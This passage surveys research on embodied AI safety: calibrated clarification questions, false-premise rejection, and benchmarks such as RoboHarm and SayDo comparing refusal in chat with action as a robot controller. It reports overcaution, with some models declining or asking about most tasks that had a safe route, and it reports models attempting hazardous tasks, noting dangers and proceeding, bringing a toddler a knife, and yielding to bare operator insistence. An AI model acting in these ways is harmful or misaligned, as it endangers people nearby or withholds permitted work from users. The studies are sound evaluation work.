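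For each of N examples, the experimenter calculates a score s = 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the right option. If the acceptable error rate is ε, the cutoff τ comes from the k-th smallest score:

k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

τ = 1 − s₍ₖ₎

The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. The robot keeps every option with a probability of at least τ. If one option remains, it acts, and if more than one remains, it asks.

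Suppose there are 19 examples and the acceptable error rate is 10%, so k = 18. The 18th smallest score is the second largest, and it belongs to the example where the model gave the right option the second-lowest probability across all 19 examples. If that probability was 0.21, then τ = 0.21. The robot then hears "bring the milk" in two different kitchens.

| Next step | Two kinds of milk | Only whole milk |
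|---|---|---|
| Take the whole milk | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Take the oat milk | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Take the juice | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Something else | 0.05 | 0.03 |

In the first kitchen, two options pass the cutoff and the robot asks which milk to bring. In the second, it fetches the whole milk without asking.

The 90% guarantee comes from ranking the scores. If the new request comes from the same source as the 19 examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all 20 are ranked. The robot keeps the right option if the new score is among the lowest 18, which has a probability of 18/20, or 90%. If the user then answers the robot's questions correctly, the robot chooses the right step at least 90% of the time.

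The 90% is an average over requests, so the robot could do better on clear requests and much worse on confusing ones. The guarantee no longer holds if the robot moves to a home where people ask for different things. It covers only the choice of step, not dropped cartons. It also doesn't limit how often the robot asks. A model that always gave each of the four options a probability of 0.25 would have a cutoff of 0.25, so the robot would keep all four and ask about every request, and it would still satisfy the guarantee.

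Tasks with several steps need stricter calibration. If a robot has a 90% chance of choosing each step correctly and the steps are independent, it gets a five-step task entirely right only 59% of the time. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole plans, using the lowest probability the model gave to a correct option at any step.

The acceptable error rate should also depend on the stakes. Let p be the true probability that the best option is right, c the cost of a question and H the harm from a wrong action. A question that always gets a correct answer is worthwhile if

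(1 − p)H > c

A robot that is 90% sure it has understood an instruction should ask for clarification only if a mistake would be more than ten times as bad as having to ask. That is unlikely for milk but easily true for medicine, so using the same confidence cutoff for both would lead to too many questions about milk or too few about medicine.

Benchmarks can measure how often a robot asks needless questions by pairing each ambiguous request with an unambiguous one. *AmbiK* (Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) pairs written requests to a kitchen robot this way, but it tests language models on text. Conformal prediction is harder to apply to a VLA, because a VLA doesn't produce a list of options with probabilities.

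### Rejecting a false premise

A request has a false premise if it assumes something untrue, such as that there is milk in the fridge when there is none. The missing-object tests showed that trained policies handle these requests badly. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that vision-language models can recognise infeasible instructions before they are trained to control robots, so the finished policies may have lost this ability or may not use it.

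*Do What? Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Reject the Impossible* (Hsieh et al., 2025) trains a VLA on ordinary instructions paired with false-premise ones. Its method, Instruct-Verify-and-Act, teaches the policy to detect the false premise, reply in words and suggest something it could do instead. Tests should score these abilities separately, because a robot asked for milk may correctly report that there is none and then offer something else that isn't there.

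When impossible requests are rare, even a robot that detects them well can annoy users by rejecting ordinary ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 requests are impossible, and the robot rejects 90% of those and 5% of the rest. It correctly rejects 45 requests and wrongly rejects about 48, so more than half of its rejections are mistakes.

It can also be hard to tell that a request is impossible. If a robot is asked for milk and can't see any, the milk may be behind a closed door, so the robot should look in the likely places before reporting that there is none. A benchmark that rewards robots for rejecting such requests immediately would penalise a robot for looking.

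General-purpose models can explain a problem in words, but they don't always notice it. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six of them on eleven tasks, each in six settings ranging from a chat question about an imagined robot to control of a simulated arm. In one task, the mug the robot is meant to handle is only a picture on a monitor, and trying to grasp it would damage the screen. The models went ahead in none of 60 trials in the first chat setting, 50 of 60 when they controlled the robot from a written sensor log, and 30 of 60 when they controlled the simulated arm with camera images.

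The 50 failures are partly due to the wording of the log, which placed the mug "on the screen". Most models took this to mean a real mug was standing on the monitor. When given camera images, the three models whose weights are not public recognised that the mug was a picture. The three open-weight models had 30 simulator trials in total, so they probably accounted for nearly all the failures in the simulator.

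### RoboHarm

Robocurve's RoboHarm, published in September 2026, tested whether systems that control real robot arms decline dangerous requests. One of its five tasks involves violence towards a baby doll. The other four sound like chores but create hazards involving pressure, electricity, a battery or household chemicals. Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and MolmoAct2, a VLA from the research institute Ai2, each received every instruction 20 times. The table gives the counts from Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*.

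| System | Refused on safety grounds | Attempted | Completed | Completed per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20 | 80 | 34 | 42.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 | 97 | 60 | 61.9% |
| MolmoAct2 | 0 | 71 | 6 | 8.5% |

MolmoAct2 completed the fewest dangerous tasks, but it wasn't the most cautious. Digital Trends notes that it can't refuse in words. Eight days earlier, it had completed none of 100 trials on Robocurve's StationeryBench, so it probably failed here for the same reason. If it had completed the same share of its attempts as GPT-6 Astra, it would have finished about 44 dangerous tasks instead of 6. Its 29 trials without an attempt aren't evidence of caution either, since a confused policy may also do nothing useful. A harmless task requiring the same movements would help distinguish caution from confusion.

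The frontier models' totals also depend on motor skill. On the four tasks without the doll, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 attempted 158 of 160 trials. GPT-6 Astra completed 43 trials and Claude Fable 5.1 completed 34. Claude Fable 5.1 never refused any of these tasks, so its lower total doesn't show that it was more careful. An arm overheated in 25 of the 300 trials, which contributed to some failures, but leaving these trials out raises the completion rates by less than three points.

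All 20 of Claude Fable 5.1's refusals came on the doll task, which GPT-6 Astra completed 17 times. Yet stabbing a doll injures nobody, while the other four tasks could injure someone if the hazards were real. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) cautions that the surviving documentation doesn't fully establish which appliances had power or what every container held. The trials therefore show what the systems tried to do, but not necessarily how much danger they created.

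RoboHarm used one fixed wording per task, so 20 refusals in 20 trials show that a model is consistent about one sentence in one scene. The doll instruction was the only one that named a violent act, and its scene was the only one with a human-like target, so Claude Fable 5.1 might have been responding to either. To find out, Robocurve could ask for the same act on a loaf of bread, or describe the act on the doll without a violent word. It could also name the danger in the chore instructions to test whether the models had overlooked it or were willing to proceed anyway.

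### Refusing in chat and complying as a robot

*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, October 2026) tested seven general-purpose models on the RoboHarm tasks, varying how the models received and carried out the request. When a user asked for step-by-step instructions in text, the models refused 73% of the time. When a text prompt told them that they controlled a robot and asked for a plan, they refused 84% of the time. But when they received camera images and moved a simulated robot's grippers, they refused only 19% of the time. On real robots, they refused in 18% of 612 trials. When they controlled the real robots' joints instead of the gripper positions, they refused in 41% of 252 trials.

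To test whether the models refused more often in text because the text named the objects, Sun and colleagues gave them the same list of objects when they controlled the simulated robot. For three of the chores, the models had refused between 51 and 68 of 70 text requests for a plan, but they refused none as robot controllers, so knowing what the objects were was not enough to make them refuse.

The transcripts suggest several causes. Some models misidentified the object, and some named it without considering what would happen. In the 174 trials in which a model complied with the pressurised-container task, no model mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability, although the same models raised these dangers in text. In the chemical task, Claude Fable 5.1 read both warning labels in 21 of 22 trials with gripper control and still attempted the task in 18 of those 21.

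Some refusals also had doubtful reasons. Models refused the doll task 69 times before moving, and in 35 of these trials the concern was that the doll might be a real infant. A clearer camera image might have prevented those refusals. Models rarely refused after starting a task, since only 12 of 214 safety refusals came partway through.

Grover (2026), in *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, tested GPT-6 Astra on a cheap SO-101 arm with three household requests that would endanger a child or a pet. The model attempted the task in all 15 trials and completed it in four. Afterwards, Grover showed it the camera images from the start of each trial and asked whether it would carry out the instruction. It declined all 15 times, but accepted all 15 harmless requests in the same scenes. A harness could ask the model this question before each attempt.

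The harness may explain part of the difference. It included an instruction to work towards the user's goal and a command for giving up only if the goal couldn't be achieved. The model used this command after all 11 failed attempts, each time because of trouble with the movement. It mentioned the harm in only three of the 464 decisions it made while controlling the arm. But Grover didn't vary the harness, and asking the model whether to carry out an instruction prompts it to look for a reason not to.

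Asking first adds only one call to the model. There is still little evidence about false alarms. A check that wrongly stopped 2% of harmless requests would have about a 74% chance of passing all 15 of Grover's controls. In a home with 1,000 harmless requests for every dangerous one, it would cause about 20 needless refusals for each justified one. Checking only at the start would also miss hazards that arise later, such as a child walking into the kitchen.

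### Whether the models notice the danger

Alt used harder cases, in which an ordinary request is dangerous because of the scene. For example, the only free place to put a knife might be a toy box. Across the six models, dangerous actions rose from 14% of trials in chat to 47% with the simulated arm. The increase came from the three open-weight models and was largest for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose rate rose from 2% to 80%.

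In 73% of the trials that ended in a dangerous action, the model had flagged the hazard beforehand, which suggests that in most failures the model detected the danger but acted anyway. But the share was only 55% when models controlled the robot step by step, and in 32% of those failures the model didn't mention the hazard at all.

In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) emphasize misunderstanding more. They tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios. The models were nearly always safe in text, but when they controlled a simulated robot, they often failed to understand their surroundings. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the scenarios to expose failures, so these results don't estimate how often they would happen in a home.

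The two explanations call for different fixes. A robot that doesn't recognise the toddler needs better perception, while a robot that notes the danger and continues needs different training or a check that can stop it. Recording whether the model identified the hazard before it acted helps to distinguish the two cases, although a model's written reasoning may not include everything that influenced its choice.

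### The cost of refusing too often

Alt also measured unnecessary caution. Each task had a harmless version, and ten also had a version with a safe way to do what the user wanted, such as a clear strip of worktop for the knife. The table shows what the models did in this second version when they controlled the robot step by step.

| Model | Acted dangerously | Completed the task safely | Declined or asked |
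|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 38% | 31% | 31% |
| Kimi K3 | 42% | 34% | 24% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 66% | 23% | 11% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 16% | 84% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 16% | 84% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 3% | 53% | 44% |

The two GPT models took the fewest dangerous actions, but Claude Fable 5.2 was almost as safe and completed more than three times as many tasks. GPT-6 Astra also left 28% of the harmless tasks unfinished, compared with 9% to 12% for the four models from other developers. In many of these trials, the GPT models stopped to ask how to dispose of harmless laboratory liquids, which may be reasonable to ask once but not every time.

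Some of this apparent caution came from failed movements. When the models controlled the robot, 37% of the harmless tasks they left unfinished were abandoned after a command failed, for example because an object was out of reach. Tests therefore need to count refusals and failed movements separately in the harmless trials too.

GPT-6 Astra looks reckless in RoboHarm and overcautious in SayDo. Different controls may partly explain this. In SayDo, the model chose ready-made skills such as "pick" and "pour", could speak to the operator, and could stop at any point. In Grover's trials, it had to work out joint positions and had no command for declining. SayDo's laboratory records and standing procedures may also have encouraged caution. Refusal rates, like success rates, depend on the harness as well as the model, but no experiment has yet changed only the option to decline, so it is unclear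 how much that option matters.

### When the user insists

When a robot asks which milk to bring, the answer gives it information it needs, but reassurance after a refusal may not. When a model declined a request in SayDo, a scripted operator insisted up to three times without ever mentioning the hazard, first reassuring the model, then claiming authority, and finally repeating the request.

Claude Fable 5.2 carried out the original dangerous instruction in only 2 of the 220 trials in which it controlled the robot, but it gave in during 54 more after the operator insisted. The GPT models never gave in to the operator's insistence. Across all the models, 74% of these reversals came after the first reassurance.

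Alt proposes that a robot should accept an override only if it acknowledges the specific hazard. A laboratory supervisor who explains that a labelled sample has already been sterilised gives the robot a reason to reconsider, whereas "it's fine" does not. SayDo's operator never offers such an explanation, so the results don't show whether the GPT models would change their decisions if given a good reason.
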